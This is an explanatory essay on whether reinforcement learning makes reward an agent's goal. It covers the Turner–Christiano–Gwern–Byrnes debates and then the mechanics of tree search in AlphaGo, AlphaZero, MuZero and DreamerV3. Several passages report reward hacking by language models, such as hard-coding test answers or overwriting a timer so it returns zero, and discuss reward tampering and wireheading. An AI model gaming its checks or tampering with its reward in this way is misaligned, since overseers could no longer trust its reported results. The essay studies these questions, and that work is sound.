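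Turner's other answer is more persuasive. Suppose an agent gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object. Selecting for reward then selects equally strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. In the same way, if button presses and cans in the bin always occur together, selection favours neither a robot that wants the presses nor one that wants the cans in the bin over the other.

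Simplicity might break the tie in favor of reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes reward-seeking as a single goal that applies in every context, so training might reinforce it more often than it reinforces any narrower habit. Turner allows for something similar in his post. Training an agent on both mazes and sonnets might strengthen reward-based thinking in both, but strengthen a trick for solving mazes only in mazes.

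But other simple goals besides reward would also do well. An agent could instead try to maximise the return that reinforces its current action, or try to be the version that developers deploy. If the only reward comes at the end of an episode, without discounting, every action in the episode has the same return, so an agent that wants a high return for its current action behaves the same way as one that wants a high reward for the episode. Redwood Research calls this family of agents fitness-seekers. It concludes that reward-seekers are not especially privileged within the family, and that it is far from certain that any fitness-seekers will arise. This is close to Turner's point about red objects.

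*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* points out that the people who design learning algorithms are themselves agents trying to build systems with high reward, and they keep the algorithms that achieve it. In 2019, Eric Drexler had similarly distinguished between the purposes of developers, training systems and trained agents. The essay predicts that this selection by researchers will affect trained policies. A policy trained with Dreamer, whose developers worked hard to get high scores, should look more like a maximiser when it searches a maze for cheese than a policy trained with a less refined method. Turner replied that he had considered this pressure and thought it was probably too weak to produce policies that care about reward. Even if the prediction held, it wouldn't show that the policy cares about reward, because finding the cheese is the task and a policy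 that always found it might care only about cheese.

### When reward and task come apart during training

Turner's red-object example assumes that the agent gets reward exactly when it completes the task. Christiano argued that this almost never holds in practice. He expects that once a system understands the world well, "select actions that I expect would lead to reward" will score better than "try to complete the task", and that training will therefore favour it over time.

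Suppose the person with the button sometimes doesn't notice a can that lands quietly. A robot that only wants cans in the bin lowers them in gently and loses some reward, while a robot that wants button presses drops them from a height so that the person hears. The second robot earns more in ordinary episodes without going near the button. Christiano therefore thinks that limited exploration can't explain why an agent would learn to want the task done and not the reward, unless the reward matches the task perfectly, which he called "an extremely strong condition". Lukas Finnveden gave the example of an AI that learns from human ratings and could almost always do slightly better by working out which action would get the highest rating.

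Byrnes answered that the first few rewards in training may track the task well. An agent could then come to want to do the task, to get the reward, or both, and it is hard to predict which. If it wants to do the task and is already clever, it may protect that goal, as in Turner's blueberry example. Richard Ngo agreed that an agent may learn goals other than reward before training ends. Byrnes added that a small advantage in reward doesn't always decide the outcome, because other features of training, such as regularisation (a penalty that favours some networks over others), can outweigh it.

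The commenters also disagreed about whether training can strengthen reward-seeking that has barely begun. Wei Dai imagined an agent that sees its reward as an input and considers trying to increase it. He thought training would make the agent slightly more likely to decide to try. Pope replied that if the agent never tries, the update can't push it in that direction. Oliver Sourbut agreed with Pope about actions the agent has never tried, except that learning from similar actions can carry over. He added that much of the purpose of these algorithms is to ensure enough exploration.

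A small calculation shows how the two sides' points fit together. Suppose that in each episode the robot either does what would complete the task or does what it expects to bring reward. A single weight sets the probability p that it decides by reward, and deciding by reward earns δ more on average. REINFORCE then changes the weight by an average of

α · p(1 − p) · δ

per episode. If the reward is perfect, δ is zero and there is no push either way. Suppose instead that δ is 0.01, so that deciding by reward earns one extra press per hundred episodes, and that the step size α is again 0.5. Ignoring chance variation, the time until the robot decides by reward in half of all episodes is:

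| Share of decisions by reward at the start | Episodes until the share reaches half |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 2,700 |
| 1 in 100 | about 22,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 200,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 200 million |

If the advantage were ten times as large, each number would be a tenth as large. Christiano's argument therefore works well for an agent that already sometimes decides by reward, but poorly for one that almost never does. The argument also requires δ to be positive. A network with a poor understanding of the person at the desk might lose reward by trying to predict the presses, which is why Christiano limits his claim to systems with a sophisticated understanding of the world.

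Even when the reward is imperfect, the reward signal isn't the only goal that could explain the robot's behavior. The robot could collect the same extra presses through a habit of dropping cans loudly, or because it wants the person to notice its work. Neither would necessarily make it go left in Turner's corridor test, where one room has a button and the other has uncollected cans. Christiano's reply shows that we can't assume the intended task will always earn as much reward as anything else, but it doesn't refute Turner's point that many different motives are compatible with high reward.

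### What Turner concedes, and how far he takes the argument

Turner agrees with the previous section about AIXI, writing that it "will always kill you and then wirehead forever" unless its reward function is something like a constant. He considers this irrelevant to alignment in practice, because AIXI maximises reward explicitly and, as far as he knows, is not the limiting form of any real intelligence that reinforcement learning produces. He says the same of AIXI-tl, a version with limits on computing time and program length. The post doesn't argue in detail for this opinion about where real training leads.

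In September 2023 Turner added a note that the post addresses model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and the widely used PPO. The post's main analysis therefore doesn't cover planners such as AlphaZero. Turner expects similar conclusions for them, but his critics disagree. Some critics also argue that a policy gradient method could train a network that plans internally.

In a later retrospective posted under *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner says the lesson appears "everywhere in alignment", including in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers without any reward. This is compatible with the narrower note if he means that nobody should infer an agent's goals from its training signal without further argument. A claim that no algorithm can produce a reward-seeker would conflict with the note, but the post explicitly leaves open that some algorithm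 might.

The disagreement with Bengio is partly about this distinction. After hearing him speak at an alignment workshop, Turner reported that Bengio had claimed very confidently that trained policies maximise reward by default, even outside the situations they trained on. Another commenter suspected that Bengio had meant only that training searches for policies with high reward, which Turner accepts. Turner was fairly sure that Bengio had meant more, because his next slide cited Cohen's paper. Bengio and his colleagues expect tampering because a smarter agent may realise how much reward tampering brings. This argument applies only to an agent that already wants reward, and Turner asks how training would produce one.

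When large language models started cheating on programming tasks, for example by writing the answers to a program's tests directly into its code, many people took this as evidence that the models wanted reward. Turner disagreed in his follow-up, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. He replied that the models were finding unintended ways to satisfy the task specification, and that his 2022 claim was about agents that pursue the reward signal for its own sake. Writing online as TurnTrout, he made a related criticism of an OpenAI paper in 2025. OpenAI had compared its models to people who already want money, but Turner wrote that a model doesn't start out wanting reward, and that reward simply updates it.

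In the follow-up, Turner also admits that he was mistaken in 2022 to picture a robot that learns from scratch and has built up its goals by the time it discovers reward. A language model has read about reward, and about AIs that seek it, before its reinforcement learning begins. Training could therefore strengthen reward-seeking thoughts from the start, and Turner now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022. In the calculation above, this corresponds to starting further up the table.

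Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. He says a published result would prove him wrong if it showed a system choosing reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward more than 70% of the time, across diverse tasks. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, and the behaviour would have to come from standard training, without instructions or demonstrations that told it to maximise reward. As evidence for his prediction, Turner cites an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead its model Claude step by step to modify its own reward function, which Claude did in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. This result counts against reliable tampering in that setting, but as Turner says, the experiment doesn't test whether a model chooses ordinary actions for the sake of reward.

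Readers of *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* disagreed about how much the distinction matters. One thought that models such as OpenAI's o3 "want" to solve the task, understood more as what earns reward than as what people intend. This reader didn't expect o3 to short-circuit its reward if it could, but thought smarter models might become at least partial fitness-seekers. Another found literal reward-seeking plausible and argued that many people would wirehead if they could do it reliably.

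A third raised the case of an AI that was supposed to make a function run faster but instead overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. Someone replied that the timer was an input to the reward function, like a camera, so the AI had changed what the function measured and not the reward signal itself. Everitt and colleagues would still call this tampering, because their definition includes corrupting the information that a reward function uses. Turner's prediction therefore needs a clear rule for such cases, since overwriting a timer could count as influencing the reward signal or as gaming the task, depending on the definition.

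## Where reward enters the decisions of AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero

Turner's 2022 analysis covers only model-free training, which leaves open how reward works in programs that search through possible futures before they act. The best-known are DeepMind's AlphaGo (2016), AlphaZero (2017) and MuZero (2019). Like AIXI, they compare actions by a number, but that number is not always a total of predicted rewards. It can include a true reward, which the rules of a game assign to a finished game, even a simulated one; a predicted reward, which is a neural network's guess at the reward for a single step; or a learned value, which is a network's estimate of all the reward still to come.

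### How Monte Carlo tree search chooses a move

All three programs use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), because they can't check every possible continuation. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, put a game of Go at about 150 moves with about 250 legal choices each, which makes roughly 250^150 possible games. MCTS instead grows a tree of the continuations that look most promising. Each node in the tree is a position, and each branch is a move. A search consists of many simulations, and each simulation has four phases:

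1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows one branch after another until it reaches a leaf, a position at the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds the moves available at the leaf to the tree. Each gets a prior, which is the probability that a policy network assigns to that move.
3. Evaluation: it gives the leaf a number for how good the position is.
4. Backup: it passes this number back up the path, so that every branch holds the average of all the evaluations below it.

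In classic MCTS, as described in course slides from Harvey Mudd College, the program evaluates a leaf by playing a simulated game from that position to the end, then adds the final reward to every position on the path. Every evaluation in the tree is therefore a true reward from a simulated game. The DeepMind programs differ from this, and from each other, mainly in how they evaluate leaves.

During selection, the program takes the move with the highest score:

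score = Q + c · P · √n / (1 + N)

Q is the move's average evaluation so far, P is its prior, N is the number of simulations that have tried it, and n is the number that have tried any move from this position. The second term is an exploration bonus, which is large for moves to which the policy network assigns a high probability and shrinks as the program tries them. The formula is a slightly simplified version of the one that *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives for MuZero, in which c starts at 1.25 and barely grows over 800 simulations.

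As an example with invented numbers, suppose a position has three legal moves, Q runs from 0 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), and the program has run 100 simulations:

| Move | Average evaluation Q | Prior P | Simulations N | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 60 | 0.102 | 0.702 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 30 | 0.121 | 0.671 |
| C | 0.48 | 0.20 | 10 | 0.227 | 0.707 |

The next simulation tries C, although C looks worst, because the program has hardly examined it. If the new evaluation is 0.48 again, C's score drops to about 0.69 and the program returns to A. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most simulations, in this case A. A move's average can be high by luck after a few simulations, but a move only gets many simulations if its average stays high.

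The bonus has no reward term. Reward can affect the choice through Q, and through the prior if reward helped train the policy network. In two-player games, the search chooses the opponent's moves by the same rule, with values taken from the opponent's side, so the program plans against a simulated opponent that plays as it does.

### AlphaGo's mixture of simulated results and learned values

AlphaGo evaluates each leaf in two ways. A value network looks at the position and estimates the result, v. A much faster policy also plays one game from the leaf to the end, choosing moves for both sides, and the rules of Go score that game as z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Such a simulated game is known as a rollout. The evaluation of the leaf is

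V = (1 − λ) · v + λ · z

Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo played best with λ = 0.5, which weights the value network and the rollout equally. With this setting, it won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only the value network or only rollouts. For example, if the value network gives a leaf 0.2, the evaluation is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.4 when the rollout ends in a loss and 0.6 when it ends in a win.

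So half of each evaluation is a true reward from a simulated game. The score is exact, but the moves leading to it are fairly poor. The rollout policy chooses a move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the main policy network, but it predicts human experts' moves only 24% of the time, compared with 57%. The value network estimates the result of games between much stronger players, but its estimate can be wrong. Averaging over many leaves reduces the effect of both kinds of error.

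The real game doesn't produce a reward until it is over, which is too late to influence any move in it. Real rewards influence AlphaGo's play only through training, and they didn't train every part of it:

- The main policy network learned from 30 million positions in human games. Its target was the move the human had played, so reward played no part.
- The rollout policy also learned to predict human moves.
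- A second policy network started as a copy of the first and then played against earlier versions of itself. DeepMind adjusted it with a policy gradient rule like REINFORCE, using +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
- The value network learned to predict the winner of games that this second policy network played against itself.

The second policy network was trained most directly on reward, and it won more than 80% of its games against the first. Yet AlphaGo's search takes its priors from the first network, because AlphaGo played better that way. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because human players consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. The second network contributed to match play only by producing the value network's training data.

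When DeepMind trained the value network on whole human games, the network memorised their results, and its error was 0.19 on those games but 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then used 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, and the error was 0.226 on those positions and 0.234 on new ones. The resulting network was nearly as accurate as rollouts by the strong policy network, while using 15,000 times less computation. Even without rollouts, AlphaGo was stronger than every other Go program.

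### What changed with AlphaZero

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which dropped the rollouts. It learned only from games against itself, and a single network supplied both the priors and the values. AlphaZero applied nearly the same algorithm to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

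The similar names have caused confusion. A commenter in the online discussion *Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer* writes that the policy network in "AlphaGo and successors" learns to predict how often the search will explore each move. This is true of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, but AlphaGo's policy network learned from human games. People can also make the reverse mistake of assuming that AlphaZero, like AlphaGo, plays games out from the leaves of its search tree, since "Monte Carlo" originally referred to these random playouts.

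AlphaZero has the exact rules of the game as its model. It uses them to work out the position after each simulated move, detect the end of a game, and score it as −1, 0 or +1. If a simulation reaches the end of a game, AlphaZero uses that score, and otherwise it uses the learned value.

Suppose the search has run 100 simulations of a move late in a game. Ten ended in a win, worth +1 each, and the other 90 stopped at positions that the network valued at 0.3 on average. The move's average value is (10 × 1 + 90 × 0.3) / 100 = 0.37. You can't tell from this average which part came from the rules and which from the network.

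In the opening, practically all of the values AlphaZero uses in its search come from its network rather than from the results of finished games. In training, it ran 800 simulations per move. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, which gives about 35 × 35 = 1,225 combinations of one move and one reply, more than AlphaZero could try. To reach checkmate from the opening, it would have to follow a single line for dozens of moves. In a match, at a minute per move and 80,000 positions per second, it could examine about 4.8 million positions before each move, but that would still cover only a tiny share of the possible games.

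AlphaZero's search averages its estimates of many positions, which matters because it relies on them so heavily. Traditional chess programs use alpha-beta search, which assumes the best play on both sides and bases its evaluation on a single final position. If the network overrates that position by 0.8, the whole error can pass up to the current position. In an average over 100 positions, the same error changes the result by only 0.008. Silver and colleagues offer this as a reason why MCTS may work well with a neural network, whose errors can be large. Averaging doesn't fully protect against these errors, because the selection rule sends more simulations to moves with high averages, including moves the network overrates.

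In training, AlphaZero plays against itself and then adjusts its network to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + a penalty on large weights

The first term trains the value v to match z, the result of the game. The second trains the move probabilities p to match π, the share of simulations that the search gave to each move. In the example with moves A, B and C, the priors were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the search divided its simulations 60, 30 and 10, so training pushes the priors towards 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. During training, AlphaZero also adds random noise to the priors for the current position so that the search sometimes tries moves it would otherwise explore too little.

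Reward affects AlphaZero's policy indirectly, through the learned values and the search. REINFORCE multiplies its update by the return, but the policy part of AlphaZero's loss function doesn't include the game's result, z. If AlphaZero plays move A after a search and loses the game, the update still makes A more likely when the search gave it a higher probability than the prior did. The defeat also lowers the learned values of the positions that led to it, so later searches may favour other moves.

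The designers also decide what counts as the result. In training, AlphaZero's chess and shogi games counted as draws if they went on too long, whatever the position, so the network learned to predict results under this rule. Its value estimates are also specific to one game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that AlphaZero's algorithm can learn chess, shogi and Go, but that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well.

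### MuZero's predicted rewards

AlphaGo and AlphaZero need the rules of the game in order to search. MuZero learns its own model from experience, so DeepMind could also apply it to 57 Atari video games, which give points throughout play. The model consists of three learned functions:

- The representation function turns past observations, such as the last 32 frames of an Atari game, into a hidden state, a set of numbers inside the network.
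- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward for that action and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and outputs move probabilities and a value.

Training adjusts MuZero's hidden state only so that the model predicts rewards, values and search results accurately. The hidden state doesn't have to contain a picture of the screen or a list of objects. It can leave out the colour of a wall, for example, if that colour never affects rewards, values or search results.

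MuZero uses the same four phases of search, but it adds up the predicted rewards along the path to a leaf and then adds the leaf's learned value. From a position three steps above the leaf, the evaluation is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³v

MuZero uses a discount factor of 0.997 in Atari, so predicted rewards of 0, 10 and 0 followed by a leaf value of 50 give an estimated return of 9.97 + 49.55, or about 59.5. MuZero's networks produce both the predicted rewards and the leaf value. MuZero receives a true reward only after it acts, and that reward then goes into its training data.

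Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the model to look five steps ahead. They took sequences of actions that MuZero had actually played and compared its predictions with three targets at each step:

- The target for the move probabilities was the share of simulations that the search had given to each move, as in AlphaZero.
- The target for the predicted reward was the reward that MuZero had received.
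- The target for the value was the final result in board games. In Atari, it was the next ten rewards plus the search's own estimate of everything after them.

On Atari, MuZero therefore learns to predict a value target that is itself partly an estimate. If MuZero gets 1 point per step indefinitely, the ten real rewards make up about 3% of the target. Real rewards gradually affect the rest too, because the estimate ten steps later is trained on its own target, which includes another ten real rewards, and so on.

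MuZero's search uses predicted rewards in Atari but not in chess, shogi or Go. These board games have no reward until the end, and DeepMind left the reward target out of training. The search checks which moves are legal only in the current position, not deeper in the tree, and it doesn't detect the end of a game. When AlphaZero's search reaches the end of a game, it stops and uses the exact result. MuZero's search can continue past checkmate, and its network is trained to keep predicting the same result. Every evaluation in MuZero's board-game search is therefore a learned value. MuZero still matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, so a program can play at a superhuman level even if its search never uses the true result.

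MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. In Go, its play kept improving with searches up to a hundred times longer than those in training. In Atari, the improvement stopped at around 100 simulations, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this was because the learned model was less accurate than in Go.

Although MuZero plans, it also depends on exploration, because its model has to learn about rewards from the agent's own play. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player gets no points until completing a long series of correct actions, MuZero scored 0, compared with about 4,750 for human testers. This was probably because it almost never came across a reward in training. Without that experience, it could have planned for a reward only if its networks had generalised from something similar.

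### The three programs beside AIXI

Unlike AIXI, the DeepMind programs use a single model and stop looking ahead long before the last step.

| System | Source of the model | Where reward enters a decision | Search depth | What stands in for the unexplored future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | All programs that fit the past, with more weight on shorter ones | Predicted reward at every step | To the last step | Nothing, since no future is left unexplored |
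| AlphaGo | Exact rules of Go | True result of each simulated game | To a leaf, then one rollout to the end | Value network and rollout, in equal parts |
| AlphaZero | Exact rules of the game | True result, only where the search reaches the end of a game | To a leaf or the end of the game | Value network |
| MuZero | Learned from experience | Predicted reward at each step in Atari, learned value alone in board games | To a leaf | Learned value |

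MuZero in Atari comes closest to AIXI's calculation, since it learns its model and adds up predicted rewards. But the predicted rewards are usually a small part of its total. Each simulation adds at most one position to the tree, so a search with 50 simulations can't reach more than 50 steps ahead. If MuZero gets 1 point per step indefinitely, with a discount factor of 0.997, its expected return is 1 / (1 − 0.997), or about 333. Even if the search followed a single line for all 50 steps, the predicted rewards would supply only about 47 of this, or 14%, and the learned value would have to supply the rest.

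Predicted rewards can still decide between two actions. If both lead to positions worth 300, but one is predicted to collect a 10-point bonus on the way, MuZero will prefer that one. When the important consequences lie beyond the search, the learned value has more influence, and the choice depends on what the network learned in training about similar positions.

### AlphaProof and DreamerV3

DeepMind later took the AlphaZero approach from board games to mathematics. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, an agent that DAIR.AI's summary of the paper calls AlphaZero-inspired. AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A version of Google's Gemini language model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80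 million formal statements, and AlphaProof was trained by reinforcement learning to prove them. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together solved four of the six problems (Google DeepMind, *Breakthrough models AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solve advanced reasoning problems in mathematics*, 2024), a score equivalent to a silver medallist's (Nature Asia, 2025).

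Lean determines whether AlphaProof has succeeded, much as the rules of chess determine whether AlphaZero has won. AlphaProof's estimates of which approaches are promising can be wrong, but a faulty proof can't count as a success because Lean will reject it. Lean checks the proof only against the formal statement, so if the problem was mistranslated from ordinary language, AlphaProof can find a valid proof of something other than the original problem.

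DreamerV3, an agent that learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft, uses planning differently. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) introduced the agent, which consists of a world model, a value network called the critic, and a policy network called the actor.

In training, DreamerV3 starts from a situation it has experienced. The actor chooses actions, and the world model predicts their consequences over 16 steps. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) explains that these imagined sequences consist of compact internal states rather than pixels. DreamerV3 combines the predicted rewards with the critic's estimate of what comes later, then adjusts the actor with the REINFORCE rule, using the critic's estimate as the baseline too. With a discount factor of 0.997 and a steady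 reward, the imagined steps account for less than 5% of the return, and the critic supplies the rest.

The actor learns from predicted rewards instead of the ones the agent received. Hafner and colleagues noticed that early in training, the untrained network could predict large rewards at random, which could delay learning. They fixed this by setting its initial reward predictions to zero. Real rewards still matter, because the world model learns to predict them and the critic also trains on recorded experience.

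During play, DreamerV3's actor chooses each action from the world model's summary of what the agent has seen so far, without planning ahead or comparing the rewards that different actions would bring. MuZero runs a new search during play, so a change in its reward predictions can alter its next move. In DreamerV3, changing only the reward predictor would not affect behaviour until further training had changed the actor.

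## Whether tree search makes reward the goal of the system

When AlphaZero's search reaches the end of a game, it gets the exact result from the rules, but it scores all other positions with its network's estimates. Turner and Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, debated in 2023 and 2024 whether a program like this aims for reward. Gwern thinks it does, because longer searches replace more of the estimates with true results. Turner thinks AlphaZero as a whole does not, because most of its strength comes from the learned estimates.

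### The exchange between Gwern and Turner

Gwern asked in what sense a tree search does not optimise the reward. Turner answered that it does, and that his 2022 post had been about model-free policy gradient methods. Gwern later quoted this answer in the comments on *Non-myopia stories* as a concession about planners in general. Turner objected that he had meant only searches that score their leaves with the reward itself. In his view, a system optimises for reward if most of its optimisation power comes from explicit search on an explicit reward criterion, as in AIXI. He said AlphaZero does not meet this condition.

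Gwern and Turner returned to the subject in the comments on Turner's *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024). Gwern accused Turner of dismissing planners such as AlphaZero as annoying exceptions. Turner replied that AlphaZero was not an exception, because training an evaluator on a reward signal and then improving it through search does not make the trained system care about that signal. The system might instead aim at something that correlated with reward in the past, such as winning, capturing pieces "or something stranger".

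Gwern answered that a long enough search converges on the complete, true game tree, with the true reward at every leaf, and corrects any errors in the network's estimates. On this account, the network is a cache. A cache stores earlier results so that a program doesn't have to repeat a calculation, and adding one does not change which function the program computes.

Gwern's evidence is how Go programs play. They give up territory to make the win safer when they are ahead, and take big risks when they are behind. Suppose one move wins 90% of the time, usually by 20 points, and another wins 95% of the time by half a point. A person who likes big wins might choose the first, but the programs choose the second because the search passes back only wins and losses, not the margin.

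This is good evidence that the programs don't aim for points. It is weaker evidence about the effect of search, since a value network that has learned from wins and losses would also prefer the second move without any search. It also doesn't show whether the programs pursue winning or the reward signal, because the two always occur together in these games.

A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* proposed a middle position, writing that AlphaGo-style programs combine a part that directly maximises reward with learned heuristics that guide it and are themselves distilled from the search results. Turner answered that he would call such an agent "reward-driven" if it was effective and most of its optimisation came from the direct part. He didn't think this was true of AlphaZero, which he said was still extremely good without its search.

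### A tree with two moves

A small example shows what each of them means. A program must choose between moves A and B. Its network rates positions from 0 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), and it gives 0.7 to the position after A and 0.55 to the position after B. In fact, A loses. For simplicity, suppose the program plays the move with the highest average evaluation.

| Search below move A | Average for A | Average for B | Move played |
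|---|---|---|---|
| None after the first evaluation | 0.70 | 0.55 | A |
| Nine more simulations, all reaching lost games | 0.07 | 0.55 | B |
| Nine more simulations, all stopping at positions the network rates at 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.55 | A |

In the second row, A's average is (0.7 + 9 × 0) / 10 = 0.07. Three lost games would be enough to make the program switch to B. A's average is 0.56 with two losses and eight estimates of 0.7, and 0.49 with three losses and seven estimates, which is below B's. AlphaZero's own selection rule would switch to B even sooner.

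The second row matters most for Gwern's argument. The network rated A highly, but the search found that A loses, and the program dropped it without anyone retraining the network or correcting its estimate. Turner can point to the other two rows, where the network's evaluations decide the move. Adding simulations made no difference in the third row because they only collected more evaluations from the same network. AlphaZero's play resembles the third row in openings and is more like the second in endgames.

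### Byrnes on learned value functions

In another discussion, Steven Byrnes responded to the suggestion that reward is the target of any agent that plans by optimising a reward function. He wrote that a planner often judges an imagined future by consulting a learned value function instead of the true reward function, and is then trying to maximise that learned function. AlphaZero does this, he said, except when a game is about to end.

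Byrnes expects that a future general-purpose AI capable of planning will be built the same way. Such an AI might consider inventing a new kind of microscope, based on an idea that is still vague. He can't imagine a reward function that could score such a half-formed idea, but a learned value function could easily do so.

The difference can affect behaviour. Suppose the rubbish robot has learned to assign a high value to holding a can over the bin, and its planner looks only a few steps ahead and uses this value to score the end of each plan. If the person with the button goes home, the robot keeps carrying cans to the bin as long as its value function stays the same, although no reward will follow. A planner that added up predicted rewards to the end, using a model that included the person's absence, would predict no reward from carrying cans and so would not favour it.

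Gwern would answer that the value function comes from reward, and that further search and training will correct it. Byrnes anticipated this reply. He thinks the correction may never be complete in the real world, because the world keeps changing, there are far too many possible actions to try them all, and some actions can't be undone. A chess program can play a bad opening a million times and learn from the losses, but a robot may break after a few falls down the stairs.

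Another commenter in the same discussion thought it fair to say that a planner aims for reward if its evaluator was trained to predict reward, unless the evaluator learned something else. That exception covers most of Turner's and Byrnes's concerns.

### What convergence requires

Gwern is right about the limit. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, by Coquelin and Munos (2007), explains why for UCT, an earlier version of MCTS that has no policy network. A move's exploration bonus keeps growing until the search tries that move again, so the search tries every move infinitely often. AlphaZero's rule has the same property as long as the network gives every legal move a prior above zero. Each unfinished position contributes only one network estimate, when the search first adds it to the tree, while a finished game contributes its true result at every visit. In a finite game with exact rules,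 the true results therefore eventually far outweigh the estimates.

Tree search can take a very long time to find the highest reward. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) studies a chain of choices designed to mislead the search. In a chain of 20 steps, leaving at the first step gives a reward of 0.95, leaving at the second gives 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last, while completing the chain gives 1. Rewards fall with depth until the end of the chain, so the search keeps returning to the early exits.

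For AlphaZero's selection rule, the paper's formula gives a minimum of 2^256 simulations, or about 10^77, before the search first reaches the reward of 1. (The paper prints 2^2048 because it uses natural logarithms where the formula calls for base 2.) A full tree of 20 two-way choices has only about a million paths, so a program that checked them all would finish quickly.

The result is a worst case. Orseau and Munos assume that the network rates both actions equally at every step, that the averages contain only true rewards, and that the search revisits endings it has already scored. A network that had learned to favour staying in the chain could lead the search to the end in a few simulations. The cache comparison is strained here because a cache saves time on a calculation the program could have done anyway, and no computer could do 10^77 simulations.

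Go is much easier for UCT than the chain. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) remarks that such worst-case bounds do not explain why UCT succeeds in Go with the limited number of simulations it can run during a game. But success against opponents doesn't show that the search has converged. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, stress that strong play need not be perfect. They study the gap between the two in Connect Four and Chomp, where mathematicians can work out correct play exactly.

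Between one simulation and infinitely many, the search balances the network's habits against its estimates of value. *Accelerating MCTS with Optimized Policies* (2026) sets out a result from 2020 by Grill and colleagues that describes this balance. As the number of simulations N grows, the share of simulations that each move receives approaches the distribution π that maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − (C / √N) · KL(prior, π)

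The first term is the average estimated value of the moves. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π departs from the policy network's prior, and C is the exploration constant. The formula therefore favours high estimated value and penalises departure from the prior, with a penalty that halves each time the number of simulations quadruples.

As an example, suppose the network gives move A a prior of 0.9 and move B a prior of 0.1, but the search estimates A's value at 0.5 and B's at 0.6. With C = 1.25 and these estimates held fixed, the formula gives:

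| Simulations | Share for B, the move with the higher estimate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 19% |
| 800 | 63% |
| 80,000 | 96% |

With 50 simulations, the program still mostly follows the network's initial move probabilities. With 80,000, it almost always chooses the move with the higher estimated value. This supports Gwern's claim that search pushes the program towards maximising something, but the quantity in the formula is Q, the estimated value. More search brings the program closer to the true reward if B's 0.6 comes from finished games, but makes it follow the error more closely if the 0.6 comes from a value network that overrates B.

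A low prior can also keep the search from trying a move at all. Suppose the network gives the winning move a prior of 1 in 10,000, and the favourite move's average value is 0.5 above the value the search assigns to an untried move. Under MuZero's selection rule, the search needs nearly a million simulations to try the winning move once, but MuZero ran only 800 per move in board games.

### When the program has learned its model

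AlphaZero searches with what *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a perfect simulator of the rules. MuZero has no such simulator and searches with a learned model. Unlimited search would find the best plan according to that model, but it couldn't reveal that the model is wrong. Suppose a robot's learned model wrongly predicts a reward of 1 for dropping a can in the umbrella stand. Ten thousand simulations of this plan will all include the same error, so averaging them won't correct it.

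Acting in the real world can correct this error. The robot drops a can in the umbrella stand, receives a reward of 0, and training lowers the prediction. The opposite error is harder to correct. If the model wrongly predicts no reward for an action, the robot has no reason to choose it, and without new experience the prediction stays wrong.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how accurate MuZero's model is. The researchers trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the actual total. The predictions were nearly perfect over very short sequences, but the errors grew with length, even for behaviour the agent had practised. The errors were also larger for sequences that the agent's own policy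 was less likely to choose.

The team then replaced the policy network's priors with equal ones, so that the search would consider all actions alike, and replaced the value network with random play inside the model. This search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some extent, but much less well than the same search with the true model. With the policy network's priors restored, planning in the learned model improved on the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though far less than planning with the true model did. In Breakout it brought no improvement.

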